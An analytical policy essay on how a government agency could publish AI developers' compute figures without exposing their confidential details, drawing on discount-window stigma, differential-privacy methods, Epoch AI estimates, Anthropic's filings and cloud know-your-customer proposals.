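The Federal Reserve has already had to deal with totals over very few institutions. It makes short-term loans to banks through its discount window, and banks dislike being seen borrowing there because others may take the loan as a sign of trouble. Each of the Fed's twelve regional Reserve Banks lends to the banks in its own district, and the Fed's weekly balance sheet used to show each district's loans separately.

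In quiet times those totals covered very few borrowers. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024) report in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* that an average of 1.1 institutions had a loan outstanding on any given day from April 2014 to 10 March 2020. With so few borrowers across twelve districts, a district total above zero was usually one bank's loan. The total didn't identify the bank, but if there were already rumors about a large bank in San Francisco and the San Francisco total jumped, traders could guess that the bank had borrowed.

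On 19 March 2020 the Fed merged each district's loans into a much larger line that also contained its securities. In a notice in *Factors Affecting Reserve Balances of Depository Institutions* (2020), the Fed said the change was meant to encourage banks to use the discount window during the pandemic, but didn't mention that the old totals exposed borrowers. Armantier and colleagues write that the district figures could help identify individual borrowers, and count "the risk of immediate public detection" among the causes of stigma that the Fed was trying to address. So the exposure was probably a reason for the change.

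A $10 billion loan would still have been visible in the new line, though it would have added less than 2% to San Francisco's total of about $538 billion that week. Steven Kelly of the Yale Program on Financial Stability explained why in an interview, Macro Musings' *Steven Kelly on the Financial Stability Implications of the Discount Window*. The Fed announces its securities purchases and divides them among the districts in a known way, so an analyst can estimate the securities part and subtract it. When the Fed isn't buying, most of the change in a district's balance sheet is loans, so she hardly needs to make this adjustment. In the week Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Wall Street Journal printed a chart of borrowing by district, estimated from balance sheet changes. It showed large amounts in San Francisco and New York, where people already knew which banks were in trouble.

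Kelly was more worried about a bank whose trouble wasn't yet public. If $10 billion of borrowing appeared in the Cleveland district, people would think of PNC, the big bank there. PNC's chief executive had made the same complaint. *Weekly Fed Report Still Drives Discount Window Stigma* (Kelly 2024), the journal article behind the interview, concludes that the weekly reports still reveal any large bank's borrowing in its district. Kelly proposes aggregating the figures a little more.

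Banks and AI developers have different secrets. At the discount window, the secret is which bank has borrowed. Thousands of banks could have, so the nationwide total is fairly safe even on a day when it consists of a single loan. With a total over five frontier developers, everybody can guess the five names, and the secret is how much compute each of them has. The Fed hid a small unknown figure inside a large one, but analysts undid the merger by estimating the rest of the large figure from public information and subtracting it. Compute totals would be open to the same subtraction wherever the other firms' figures were well enough known.

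### Coarse and late totals

Agencies have options between an exact, current total and no total. The Fed still publishes nationwide discount-window lending every week. In late March 2023, investingLive's *Fed discount window loans fall in the week* (2023) reported that this lending had dropped to $110.2 billion from $152.9 billion a week earlier, while loans from a new emergency program rose from $11.9 billion to $53.7 billion. Readers could follow how the banking system was coping without learning any borrower's name. The figures continue in FRED's *Assets*, from the St. Louis Fed's database, which lists a rise of $656 million in the week to 17 June 2026.

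The Federal Reserve also publishes data on every loan, with a lag of about two years, on its *Discount Window Lending* page. Researchers still use figures that old. McLaughlin (2024), in *Discount Window Stigma*, used them to judge how a 2003 redesign of the window had worked, and an analysis in the ABA Banking Journal found that most borrowers were only testing their credit lines, even at the height of the pandemic.

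A compute agency could do something similar by rounding the total for the five firms to the nearest million, so that 2.4 million became 2 million. Even if the second firm knew the compute of the three smallest to within 10%, it could then place the largest only between 700 and 1,080 thousand, compared with 820 to 980 thousand from the exact total. The lower limit of 700 comes only from the second firm knowing that it is not the largest. The public would still find out over a few years whether frontier compute had doubled. Publishing once a year would also make differencing harder, because several firms' new clusters would fall into the same interval.

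The agency could also publish how many firms had reported. The handbook says that agencies generally don't treat counts of businesses as sensitive, because so much about businesses is already public.

A total published two years late would give away little about training runs, since most of the models would already be on sale. It would also be of little use to anyone who wanted to know what firms were training now. In 2026, such a total would have missed all the growth of Anthropic's deal with SpaceX. Late figures would be most useful for checking whether an old threshold had covered the firms it was meant to cover.

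Delay may not remove the fear of exposure. Kelly said in the interview that releasing banks' names after two years had already proved stigmatizing. The fear should be weaker for a compute total, which contains no names. But rounding and delay protect a firm only if everyone who holds the reports applies them. If a second government publishes the same total to the nearest thousand, or publishes it the following month, the subtraction works again.

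## The argument for protecting a firm's figures instead of its name

An agency that rounds its totals or publishes them late has stopped trying to hide who the firms are. A reporting scheme could accept from the start that they will be identified. If everyone can name the few frontier developers anyway, the agency loses little by listing them and can concentrate on protecting what outsiders don't know: how large a particular run is, when it starts and ends, and whether the chips are training a new model or serving an old one. For example, it would publish K-07's name but keep its 120,000 chips and 1 March start date secret.

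The clearest version of this argument comes from employment statistics, where the large employers are just as easy to recognize.

### What Webb and colleagues protect

Most work on differential privacy tries to prevent membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record is in the data. This matters for a list of patients with a stigmatized illness, because being on the list reveals the illness. But the presence of a business such as Disneyland in a dataset is often publicly known, as Webb and colleagues point out. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages also treats each workplace's county, industry and type of owner as public, and only its employment and wage figures as confidential.

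Webb and colleagues therefore aim to stop outsiders from inferring those figures too precisely. They assume an attacker who already has a rough estimate. For example, she can count the staff in an ice-cream shop through the window, or read Disneyland's own rough figure for its staff. The agency must ensure that its statistics don't make her estimate much more precise, so that she has to pay for her own research if she wants a better one.

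To turn this into a rule, the agency chooses a range around each firm's true figure within which outsiders should find it hard to tell one value from another. Webb and colleagues call this the uncertainty interval. Its width depends on a neighbor function, written ψ, and a distance, γ. Two possible values x and y for the same firm count as close if

|ψ(x) − ψ(y)| ≤ γ

and the uncertainty interval around x contains every value close to x. If ψ is the logarithm and γ is 0.1, the interval extends about 10% either side of x, whatever the size of the firm, which is the thinking behind the p-percent rule. If ψ is the square root and γ is 0.5, the interval runs from (√x − 0.5)² to (√x + 0.5)².

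| | Employees | Interval with logarithm | Interval with square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice-cream shop | 3 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 1.5 to 5.0 |
| Disneyland Resort | 36,000 | 32,400 to 39,600 | 35,810 to 36,190 |

The 10% interval doesn't hide the shop's size, because 3 is the only whole number in it. It gives Disneyland far more protection than it needs, since the company has apparently made its size public to the nearest thousand. A margin of one or two workers hides the shop's size fairly well but would be far too narrow for Disneyland. So as firms get larger, the interval they need grows in number of workers but shrinks as a percentage of their size.

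The framework allows any neighbor function that meets both requirements. The permitted range runs from a fixed number of workers for every firm to a fixed percentage, with the square root in between. Webb and colleagues prefer the square root because it matches the error in a competitor's own research. Suppose the competitor surveys a random 1% of a region's residents and asks where they work. Her estimate for a firm with 100 local workers has a standard error of up to 100, or 100% of the firm's size. For a firm with 36,000, the standard error is up to about 1,900, or about 5%. Square-root intervals grow with firm size at the same rate as these errors.

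Another setting, μ, controls how hard it is to tell apart two values in the same interval. Suppose the competitor uses the published statistics to test whether a firm has 100 workers or 110. If she accepts a 5% risk of rejecting 100 when it is the true figure, then with μ = 1 she has at most a 26% chance of detecting that the firm has 110 when it does. Without the statistics, she would have a 5% chance by rejecting 100 at random 5% of the time. After four releases at μ = 1 from the same data, the combined μ is 2, and the 26% limit rises to 64%.

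Webb and colleagues tried their methods on a historical, confidential copy of the census, under an agreement with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and on a substitute dataset they built from public sources. The tests confirmed their warning that hiding every workplace's presence equally would ruin the statistics, but are much weaker evidence that their alternative would work for five firms, since the census covers millions of workplaces.

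### How much room public estimates leave

Webb and colleagues think their methods suit any data with a few very large records, but they didn't consider compute. To extend the framework to developers, an agency first has to ask how precisely outsiders already know each developer's compute. As a rule of thumb, a published figure reveals something new only if it is more precise than the public estimate.

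The best public estimates of developers' compute come from Epoch AI. The figures below, which it published in September 2026 in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cover all the compute that four large US developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving models. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that each true figure lies within its interval.

| Developer | Estimate, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
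|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 2.7 |

OpenAI has the narrowest interval because it disclosed its total power capacity, an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending is nearly the same but has a wider interval, from 1.14 to 2.41 million.

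Anthropic made no such disclosure, so Epoch AI relied on a leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts. That is roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations for the mismatch, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year, but doesn't settle on one.

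Compute use at DeepMind and Meta's lab is even harder to estimate, because they use their parent companies' chips. No supplier contract or satellite image can show how Google divides its data centers among search, advertising, cloud customers and DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at 32 to 67%. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges "some guesswork" in judging how uncertain these inputs are.

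The width of these intervals depends on what each company has disclosed and little on its size, which weakens the case for the square root. Among four firms whose sizes differ by less than a factor of two, γ matters more than ψ. An agency that used one γ for all of them would protect DeepMind too little or OpenAI more than necessary. If it gave each firm its own γ, some would get weaker guarantees than others, which is what Webb and colleagues disliked about earlier proposals.

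If the agency uses the square root, counts compute in thousands of H100 equivalents and sets γ to 6, the uncertainty interval around Anthropic's estimate runs from 0.81 to 1.64 million, close to Epoch AI's interval. A noisy figure published for Anthropic alone, with μ = 1, would fall in that range only about two-thirds of the time. That is too imprecise to be very useful, but a figure precise enough to help a policy analyst would help a rival just as much.

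The agency could publish a total with proportionally less noise than a single firm's figure. On the square-root scale, adding more firms to a total never makes two possible values for one firm easier to tell apart, so the agency can add the same noise to the square root of the total. The four developers have about 5.5 million H100 equivalents between them, and the noise on their total would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 million, or 16%. Hiding whether OpenAI was in the total at all, with the same μ, would require a standard deviation of about 1.7 million, or 32%.

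Even with only 16% noise, the official total would be less accurate than the sum of Epoch AI's public estimates, which has a standard deviation of about 12% if its errors for the four developers are independent. And γ = 6 is too small for DeepMind, whose public interval requires about 9, which would raise the noise to 24%.

The official total would still be useful, since a reader could combine it with Epoch AI's to reduce the error to about 10%. The same effect is a flaw in the rule of thumb, because a noisy figure for one firm that is as uncertain as the public estimate still narrows the reader's interval by about 29%, provided the two errors are independent. A figure three times as uncertain narrows it by 5%. To reveal almost nothing, an agency would have to publish a figure noticeably less precise than the public estimate.

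The publisher could also release wide bands under each firm's name, which would be simpler. Readers would learn almost nothing new about OpenAI from a band of 1 to 2 million, and the band would rule out only the bottom of Anthropic's interval. But Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's lab is almost exactly 1 million, so readers would learn which half of the interval contained the true figure. Any fixed set of bands is likely to have an edge near some firm's estimate.

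### What a listing leaves private

Epoch AI's figures cover everything a developer runs, so readers learn little from them about any one training run. One worry is that a stock-market listing would fill that gap. Anthropic, which raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), is a good test.

When Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) came out on 26 October, the total of the company's purchase commitments and leases was blank. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) described the figure as redacted, but Anthropic had stated on the cover that the prospectus was "not complete and may be changed", and it filled in the total a week later. National Law Review's analysis of the filing found that the whole table of obligations had been blank since Anthropic's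 first confidential draft in June.

Readers can't tell from the $895.4 billion total where all the money is going. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements without a fixed commitment. Without similar arrangements, the contracts in the list that Tom's Hardware compiled from the October filing come to about $637 billion. So roughly $250 billion, more than a quarter of the commitments, probably belongs to deals outside that list, some of which Anthropic may have signed or enlarged since that filing.

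A reader also can't easily convert spending into a number of chips. By 10 November, Anthropic put the amount due in the 12 months after 30 September at $70.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). At an assumed price of $1 to $3 per H100 equivalent per hour, that would rent 2.7 to 8.1 million H100 equivalents for a year. Prices vary a lot. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

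Anthropic also didn't say in the October filing how it divides its compute between training and research, and described compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Readers can still set some limits, because the company reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $2.38 billion on serving customers. Allowing for free users, Tom's Hardware calculated that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use.

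At $1.50 per chip-hour, K-07's 120,000 chips would cost about $390 million for 90 days, so $5.93 billion would cover 15 such runs. Nobody could tell from these accounts whether Anthropic had done one giant run, several like K-07's or thousands of small experiments. Readers could learn part of the answer from one line of a compute report on K-07.

To protect a run, an agency would have to protect each fact in that line separately. Webb and colleagues allow a different neighbor function and distance for each confidential value, so the agency could hide the chip count within a percentage and the start date within a fixed number of weeks. It would have to do both, because if it blurred the chip count but printed the exact dates, a rival would still know when to expect the next model. Purpose is harder to protect because there is no interval around "training", so the agency can only publish it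 or leave it out.

### What a regulator needs to know

The simplest way to protect a fact that a government doesn't need is not to collect it. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines what the US government could constitutionally demand from compute providers. Lu accepts requiring providers to report "objective compute metrics", such as how much processing power a customer used and how long the training lasted, but objects to rules that would require them to make subjective judgments or look into a customer's data.

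Her main example of a rule that goes too far is the January 2024 Commerce proposal on foreign customers of cloud providers. Providers would have reported the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses. They would also have had to decide whether the model could aid malicious cyber activity, and the draft did not specify how. A provider might have needed to inspect the model or its training data, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption that prevents even the provider from accessing them.

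Lu's distinction doesn't help developers keep secrets from their rivals. A government can most easily justify collecting a run's size and duration, which are also the facts a competitor most wants. Lu is concerned with governments reading users' data, so a rule could fully address her concern and still reveal a developer's release schedule. Her argument does suggest that the developer should report a run's purpose, since a provider may be unable to see what an encrypted workload is doing.

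Vague figures alone would be a poor basis for the agency's oversight. Suppose each provider rounded its reports to the nearest 100,000 chips. A developer with 49,000 chips at each of eight providers would have 392,000 in all, but every report would show zero. The agency therefore has to collect exact figures, add them up and blur only what it releases. Webb and colleagues' framework likewise assumes that the agency holds the true data, so it doesn't protect against theft or an inside leak. CCIA's complaint about sending answers by email would also still stand.

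Outsiders who want to check on the agency, such as legislators or researchers, have a stronger complaint. If they see only blurred figures, they can't tell whether the agency is applying its threshold correctly to a customer close to it. With an error of up to a factor of 1.4, K-07's 120,000 chips could be anything from 86,000 to 168,000, and the threshold in the 2024 proposal was about 100,000. The same blur would leave no doubt that a developer with more than a million chips was over the threshold.

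Customers near the threshold also have a reason to keep their names secret. If the agency lists K-07 by name, a rival learns that K-07 has at least 100,000 chips, which rules out the bottom of the interval. If a firm isn't on the list, its rivals learn that it has fewer. Being on the list reveals nothing new about OpenAI's size, so the case for publishing names is good for the largest developers and weaker for firms closer to the threshold.

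### Public estimates that keep improving

Another objection is that firms won't be able to keep their figures secret as outsiders get better at estimating them. Epoch AI estimates from spending that OpenAI had 506,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024. Using the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed lowers the estimate to 384,000 and narrows the interval. If other developers disclose their power capacity, their intervals should narrow too.

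But estimates of the past can improve while the present stays uncertain. Epoch AI's September 2026 figures described December 2025, and by the time they came out, Anthropic had added SpaceX and CoreWeave as suppliers. Developers growing this fast are hard to measure from outside, so a current quarterly report could reveal much more than the table suggests. Once the public can estimate an old figure well, the agency can publish it more precisely without much further harm.

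The agency would do more damage by overestimating what the public knew than by underestimating it. If it had treated the leaked 1.4 gigawatts as common knowledge and published Anthropic's compute with a narrow margin, every competitor could have used that figure to settle the disagreement between the power and spending estimates.

The agency also can't take back what it has published, so it matters how well a release protects a firm's figure after later disclosures. Suppose the agency rounds the four developers' total of about 5.5 million to 6 million, and the other three later disclose their exact compute for that date. A reader can subtract their 3.93 million and conclude that DeepMind had between 1.57 and 2.57 million, which rules out more than a third of Epoch AI's interval. If the agency instead added noise to the square root of the total, the same subtraction would give a result with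 a standard deviation of about 0.9 million, roughly twice that of Epoch AI's estimate. The guarantee that comes with the noise holds even if the reader knows every other firm's figure.

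## The argument that privacy designs are for smaller customers

The four developers in Epoch AI's estimates are a tiny share of cloud customers, who also include hospitals, universities, small software firms and people running a personal website. A coded record of one of these other customers could describe thousands of others, so codes and noise can protect them in a way they can't protect OpenAI. On this view, it matters little that a privacy design fails to hide a frontier developer, because the design is meant to protect everyone else. The argument draws on a dispute about cloud customers' records and on research into business statistics, which isn't about computing.

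### Checking every customer

The dispute concerns the Commerce Department's proposal on the foreign customers of cloud providers, published in the Federal Register on 29 January 2024 (CCIA, 2024). It applied to companies that rent out processing power, storage and networks. Slack, Duffy and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick pointed out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal's definition of these companies also covered content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name services, which websites of every kind use.

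Providers would have had to find out whether each user was a US person or a foreigner, which meant asking Americans for documents too. For each foreign user, they would have collected a name, address, email address, phone number, account number and card or cryptocurrency details, along with the IP address, date and time of every access to the account. They would have kept all this for a long time and handed it to the Commerce Department on demand, according to CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. For example, a US provider would have recorded every login by a dentist in Porto who kept her appointment book on a rented server.

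Another part of the proposal would have required the reports on foreign customers' training runs that Lu criticized. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, say the reports would also have included the expected amount of compute, the start and end dates, and any security breaches the customer had suffered, among other details. They thought US officials could argue that the AI rules would at first affect only a handful of foreign companies. So in the same proposal, the department planned to identify every foreign account holder and to collect training plans from a few of them.

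In its formal comments, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a non-profit that works on privacy and civil liberties, supported the goal of preventing malicious cyber activity. It objected that collecting and storing so much data goes against data minimization, the practice of gathering no more than one needs, and might put providers in breach of European privacy law. It also argued that the AI reports would violate the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law that bars providers from giving the government customer records without a subpoena or other legal process. Two lawyers, Salgado and Litt (2024), made the same argument in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*. CDT asked the department to drop the compelled disclosures, limit them to companies the Act doesn't cover, or explain how they could be lawful. In any case, it asked the department to collect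 less data and keep it for less time.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition of companies and human-rights groups, warned that governments would order providers to turn over the stored data and that hackers would try to steal it. A pseudonym would not protect against either, since the provider would still hold the dentist's real name and login times.

Industry groups wanted to treat the two populations separately. In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), several associations asked the department to split the rule in two so it could consider the AI reports on their own. They also said providers don't readily have the information those reports required. Allison and Triolo suggested that developers could report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. Cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had filed its notice.

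When the comment period closed in April 2024, the department was aiming for final rules by the end of that year, but in 2025 Lu was still discussing the proposal as a draft. The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one of them, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025. The other, which he signed in January 2021, is the source of the customer checks, so the part of the proposal that affects ordinary customers could outlast the part about AI. It is unclear whether the department still plans to finish either part.

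### A check that starts at very high compute

A few months before the proposal came out, Egan and Heim (2023) suggested examining only the largest customers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The provider would add up the operations each customer buys and start asking questions only when the total approached a threshold. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the leading models of 2023. At that level, they wrote, the scheme would capture only "a handful of models" and affect few customers of a few US providers.

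Providers bill for chips by the hour, so they need no new information to add up a customer's operations. They multiply the hours by the speed of the chip, without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim propose warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reaches the threshold without passing the check would lose access. Egan and Heim expect this to be rare, since an order of this size usually goes through a sales team, which wants to know who will pay.

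The check is far more intrusive than anything the January proposal would have required of the dentist. The provider might ask who the company's directors and board members are, for the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of its owners, and for an outline of what it wants the compute for. The provider would then report the customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile. A customer might match because an owner has strong ties to a country of concern, because its source of funds is unclear, or because it requests much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models. A frontier developer about to train with a record amount of compute could meet that last condition without any other cause for suspicion.

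Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far below or far above the threshold. This is easy to believe for small customers. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, as in the later BIS proposal, a start-up running eight H100s continuously at full speed would need 400 years to reach it. The expectation is less certain for companies that use AI heavily without training frontier models. A company that served customers with 9,500 H100s, running at a third of their peak speed, would reach 10^26 operations in a year. The scheme is aimed at training, but Egan and Heim acknowledge that a provider can't always tell training from serving. The way the chips are networked offers a clue.

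They also mention a tiered version, in which the provider checks everyone lightly and customers above the threshold thoroughly. The provider would then hold records on small customers like the dentist again, though perhaps with less in them.

### A guarantee that weakens as a record grows

Seeman and colleagues introduced per-record differential privacy, a formal way to protect small records more than large ones. Ordinary differential privacy sets the same limit for every record on privacy loss, which measures how much a published figure helps someone tell whether the record is in the data. In the per-record version, the limit depends on the record's size, and the agency publishes the rule that connects the two. A firm can use the rule to find its own loss because it knows its own size, but the agency can't publish each firm's loss, since anyone could use it to work out the firm's size.

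*Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024), by Finley, Caruso and colleagues, some of them researchers at the US Census Bureau, shows what can go wrong with unit splitting, a method from Seeman and colleagues. In the example, an agency wants to publish the total number of employees in six workplaces. It cuts each record into pieces of at most 10 employees and adds enough noise to the total to hide any one piece. A firm with k pieces then has k² times the privacy loss of a firm with one piece.

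| Workplace | Employees | Pieces | Loss with splitting | Loss with fourth root | Loss with logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shops, each | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Larger shop | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Services | 20 | 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Hospitality | 30 | 3 | 9 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Technology | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 12.5 | 10.6 |

The technology firm's loss is a million times that of a five-employee shop. The noise has a standard deviation of about 7 employees, so someone who knows that the other five workplaces employ 70 people can subtract them and estimate that the technology firm employs 10,000, give or take about 14. The shops are much better protected. If an attacker tests whether a particular shop is in the data and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, she will detect a shop with a loss of 1 at most 41% of the time.

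The last two columns use a method of Finley and colleagues that makes the loss grow more slowly. The agency adds noise to the fourth root of the total, rather than to the total itself, and then converts the result back. The fourth root of 10,000 is 10 and the fourth root of 5 is about 1.5, so on this scale the technology firm has at most about seven times as much influence as a shop. Its loss is then about 45 times the shop's. Using logarithms instead of fourth roots reduces this to about 26 times.

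Converting the result back magnifies the noise. With the table's settings and a true total of 10,070, the published total would have a standard deviation of about 8,800 for the fourth root and about 74,000 for the logarithm. The table shows how fast the privacy loss grows under each method, but an agency that wanted a usable total would have to choose weaker settings, which would raise every loss in the last two columns.

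Finley and colleagues' other method adds noise directly to the total but draws it from a heavy-tailed distribution, so very large errors are more common than with a bell curve. A reader who sees a surprisingly high total therefore can't be as sure that a large firm caused it. With a standard deviation of 1,000, a 10,000-employee firm has a privacy loss of 50 under bell-curve noise and about 10 under one of the heavy-tailed distributions. A five-employee shop's loss rises about 2,000-fold, but only to 0.03. In general, small firms may have more privacy loss when the loss grows more slowly for large firms.

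They tested both methods on simulated records of 323,402 workplaces. Half had no more than two employees, and the largest had 19,589. Heavy-tailed noise reduced the worst privacy losses without making the totals noticeably less accurate. They thought the version using logarithms was probably too inaccurate to use, because at least three-quarters of its totals were off by more than 10%.

Finley and colleagues accept weaker protection for large firms because these firms often have to publish otherwise confidential figures, so one more disclosure does them less harm. The public also gets a more accurate total. Anthropic only partly fits this description because its prospectus left out its number of chips, and a large unlisted company may have published even less. As with Epoch AI's estimates, a firm's size is only a rough guide to how much about it is public.

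### Why should large firms get less?

A frontier developer's lawyers would probably object to any rule that gave their client a millionth or a forty-fifth of the protection a shop receives. Finley and colleagues note that the law forbids the Census Bureau to reveal the data of any specific business. That duty applies to businesses of any size, and the confidentiality clause that BIS relied on in 2024 didn't distinguish large firms from small ones either.

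Seeman and colleagues answer that society may expect different degrees of privacy for large and small groups of people. That is plausible for the number of employees, which anyone near a big workplace can estimate, but less plausible for the start date of a training run. A developer would also get little comfort from a published formula that applies to everyone if it leaves only the largest firms exposed.

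A better reply is that equal protection may not be possible. Hiding whether the largest of five developers is included in a total takes noise of about half the total. If an agency insists on equal protection, it may have to publish nothing. The public would then lose the figures, and the small firms would have no more privacy than under the unequal rule.

This argument holds only when a total includes both large and small firms. If every firm in the total is a frontier developer, a rule that gives larger firms less protection leaves all of them less protected, and there are no small firms for the noise to protect. An agency publishing such a total would do better to decide how much of each firm's compute it is willing to reveal.

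If a total does include firms of different sizes, the agency could base protection on whether a firm is publicly listed as well as on its size. Seeman and colleagues allow different splitting rules for separate groups, such as industries. A compute agency could use this to split listed companies' records into many pieces and private companies' records into few, giving private firms smaller privacy losses. It could publicly defend its reason for the difference. Seeman and colleagues caution that splitting a record more finely leaks more information about it, and they leave open what an attacker might learn from the published rule itself.

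### Customers that a threshold already exempts

With a high threshold, the agency holds no records on small customers for a code or noise to protect. A five-person start-up renting a few chips would have been as safe from BIS's 2024 scheme without a privacy design as with one. This objection is correct for a scheme that collects records only above a threshold that high, provided the agency can enforce the threshold without examining customers below it.

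The threshold is hard to enforce. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and Egan and Heim recount how some customers responded by breaking up their deposits, a practice known as structuring that is now a crime. A developer could similarly split a training run between several accounts. To catch this, a provider has to look for signs that accounts below the threshold belong to one customer, and most of the accounts it examines will belong to separate, smaller customers.

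If the developer splits its work between providers, the providers have to compare customers. The crudest way is to exchange lists, which would show each company all its rival's customers. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. A small customer that uses only one provider would stay hidden from the other. The method needs something to match, such as a tax number, so it could miss a contract signed through a subsidiary. Providers may also need legal protection, since US antitrust law can restrict what competitors tell each other.

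Customers can also grow past a threshold. Egan and Heim cite estimates that the compute used in training was doubling every six to 12 months. At that rate, a customer at a sixteenth of the threshold would reach it in two to four years, by which time the frontier would probably have moved well beyond it. They want the government to review the threshold regularly, but it could end up lowering the threshold rather than raising it, because better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. A lower threshold would gradually bring more firms into the files that aren't frontier developers.

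Adding noise to totals does not protect exempt customers, but other designs do. If a provider deletes login records it no longer needs, as CDT wanted, or matches customers without exchanging lists, it protects people who will never appear in a compute report.

### A mid-size firm with a rare chip

Some firms, between start-ups and frontier developers in size, are large enough to appear in a broad reporting scheme but too small to get press coverage. Little about them is public, so the argument that frontier developers can be given weaker protection because much about them is already known doesn't apply. Unlike start-ups, they may also have too few similar firms to hide among.

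In an invented example, an agency publishes coded records of every customer with at least 1,000 H100 equivalents, and 40 customers qualify. Linden, a privately owned company that designs drugs, has 3,000 H100 equivalents in Corvid chips, which come from a small manufacturer, at a site in Harlow County. Maple, which makes customer-service software, has the same amount of compute, all in Nvidia chips in Ashby County. The table shows how many of the 40 records still match each company as a reader adds one field at a time.

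| Field | Linden's record | Records that match | Maple's record | Records that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,000 to 5,000 | 25 | 1,000 to 5,000 | 25 |
| Chip | Corvid | 3 | Nvidia | 20 |
| County | Harlow | 1 | Ashby | 8 |
| Workload | Molecular simulation | 1 | Language models | 6 |

Linden's record is the only one of its kind, but the reader needs one outside fact, such as a job advertisement, to identify its owner. If Linden is looking for an engineer in Harlow County who can program Corvid chips, she can guess that the record is Linden's. If Linden also has at least 1,000 H100 equivalents there, the record must be Linden's, because the agency's list is complete and contains no other match. A similar advertisement from Maple would leave her with six possible records.

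She also learns more from Linden's record than she would from OpenAI's, because she knew less about Linden before the agency published anything. She might have guessed that Linden had between 200 and 10,000 H100 equivalents, so the top of her range was 50 times the bottom. The top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI was only 1.8 times the bottom. A rival drug company that found Linden's record would learn how large its computing effort was and when it began.

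Suppose the agency publishes only totals by county and chip type, and protects them by splitting records into pieces of 100 H100 equivalents. Customers with 100 or fewer, if the scheme covered any, would have a privacy loss of 1. Linden's records make 30 pieces, so its loss is 900. The noise has a standard deviation of about 71, and Linden is the only customer behind the Harlow County total for Corvid chips, so a reader can estimate its compute to within about 5%. Official statistics have the same problem. Seeman and colleagues mention rural areas where a single hospital or large retailer provides most of the jobs, though it may be unremarkable nationally.

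Heavy-tailed noise with the same standard deviation would cut Linden's loss from 900 to about 22, but the published total would be within 18 H100 equivalents of the truth half the time. Heavy-tailed distributions combine occasional huge errors with many very small ones, so they make it harder to be certain about Linden's size without making it much harder to guess well.

The agency can help Linden more by removing the fields that make it unusual. Without the chip type, county and workload, Linden's coded records would be those of just one of 25 customers in its size band. The agency loses little, since few people need to follow a 3,000-chip drug company from quarter to quarter, and it can keep the full records for its own use. But it has to look for customers like Linden one by one, because a rule based on size alone would treat Linden and Maple the same.

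A threshold of 10^26 operations would protect Linden better than any of this, since the agency would receive no record to publish. But the exemption might not last. At a third of their peak speed, Linden's chips perform about 3.2 × 10^25 operations a year, so if the provider counted from the start of the contract, Linden would trigger Egan and Heim's 80% warning after about two and a half years.

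## The argument for naming frontier developers openly

If an agency published their names, OpenAI would lose almost nothing, but Linden would lose a secret, because few outsiders know how much compute it has. A government could therefore name the largest developers in its records instead of replacing their names with codes.

A code such as K-07 hides a frontier developer mainly from the people who could do it the least harm. A rival developer or an investment fund can pay someone to identify the company by comparing K-07's record with contracts and satellite images. A resident of Ashby County who wonders whose chips are using so much of the local power supply probably can't do that, and neither can a state legislator with two assistants.

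Codes also lead readers to guess wrong. The reader who matched K-07 to Fir was about 90% sure, so about one such guess in ten is wrong. If a newspaper wrongly named Fir, the company might have to disclose more about its contracts than the report contained to clear itself.

Officials need names for more practical reasons. An agency that gets a worrying answer about how a developer guards its model weights has to know which developer to contact. Legislators need to know which firms the agency oversees to check that it treats similar firms alike. But an agency can know a name without publishing it, so its own needs don't settle whether the public should know it too.

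### What the Supreme Court decided about AT&T

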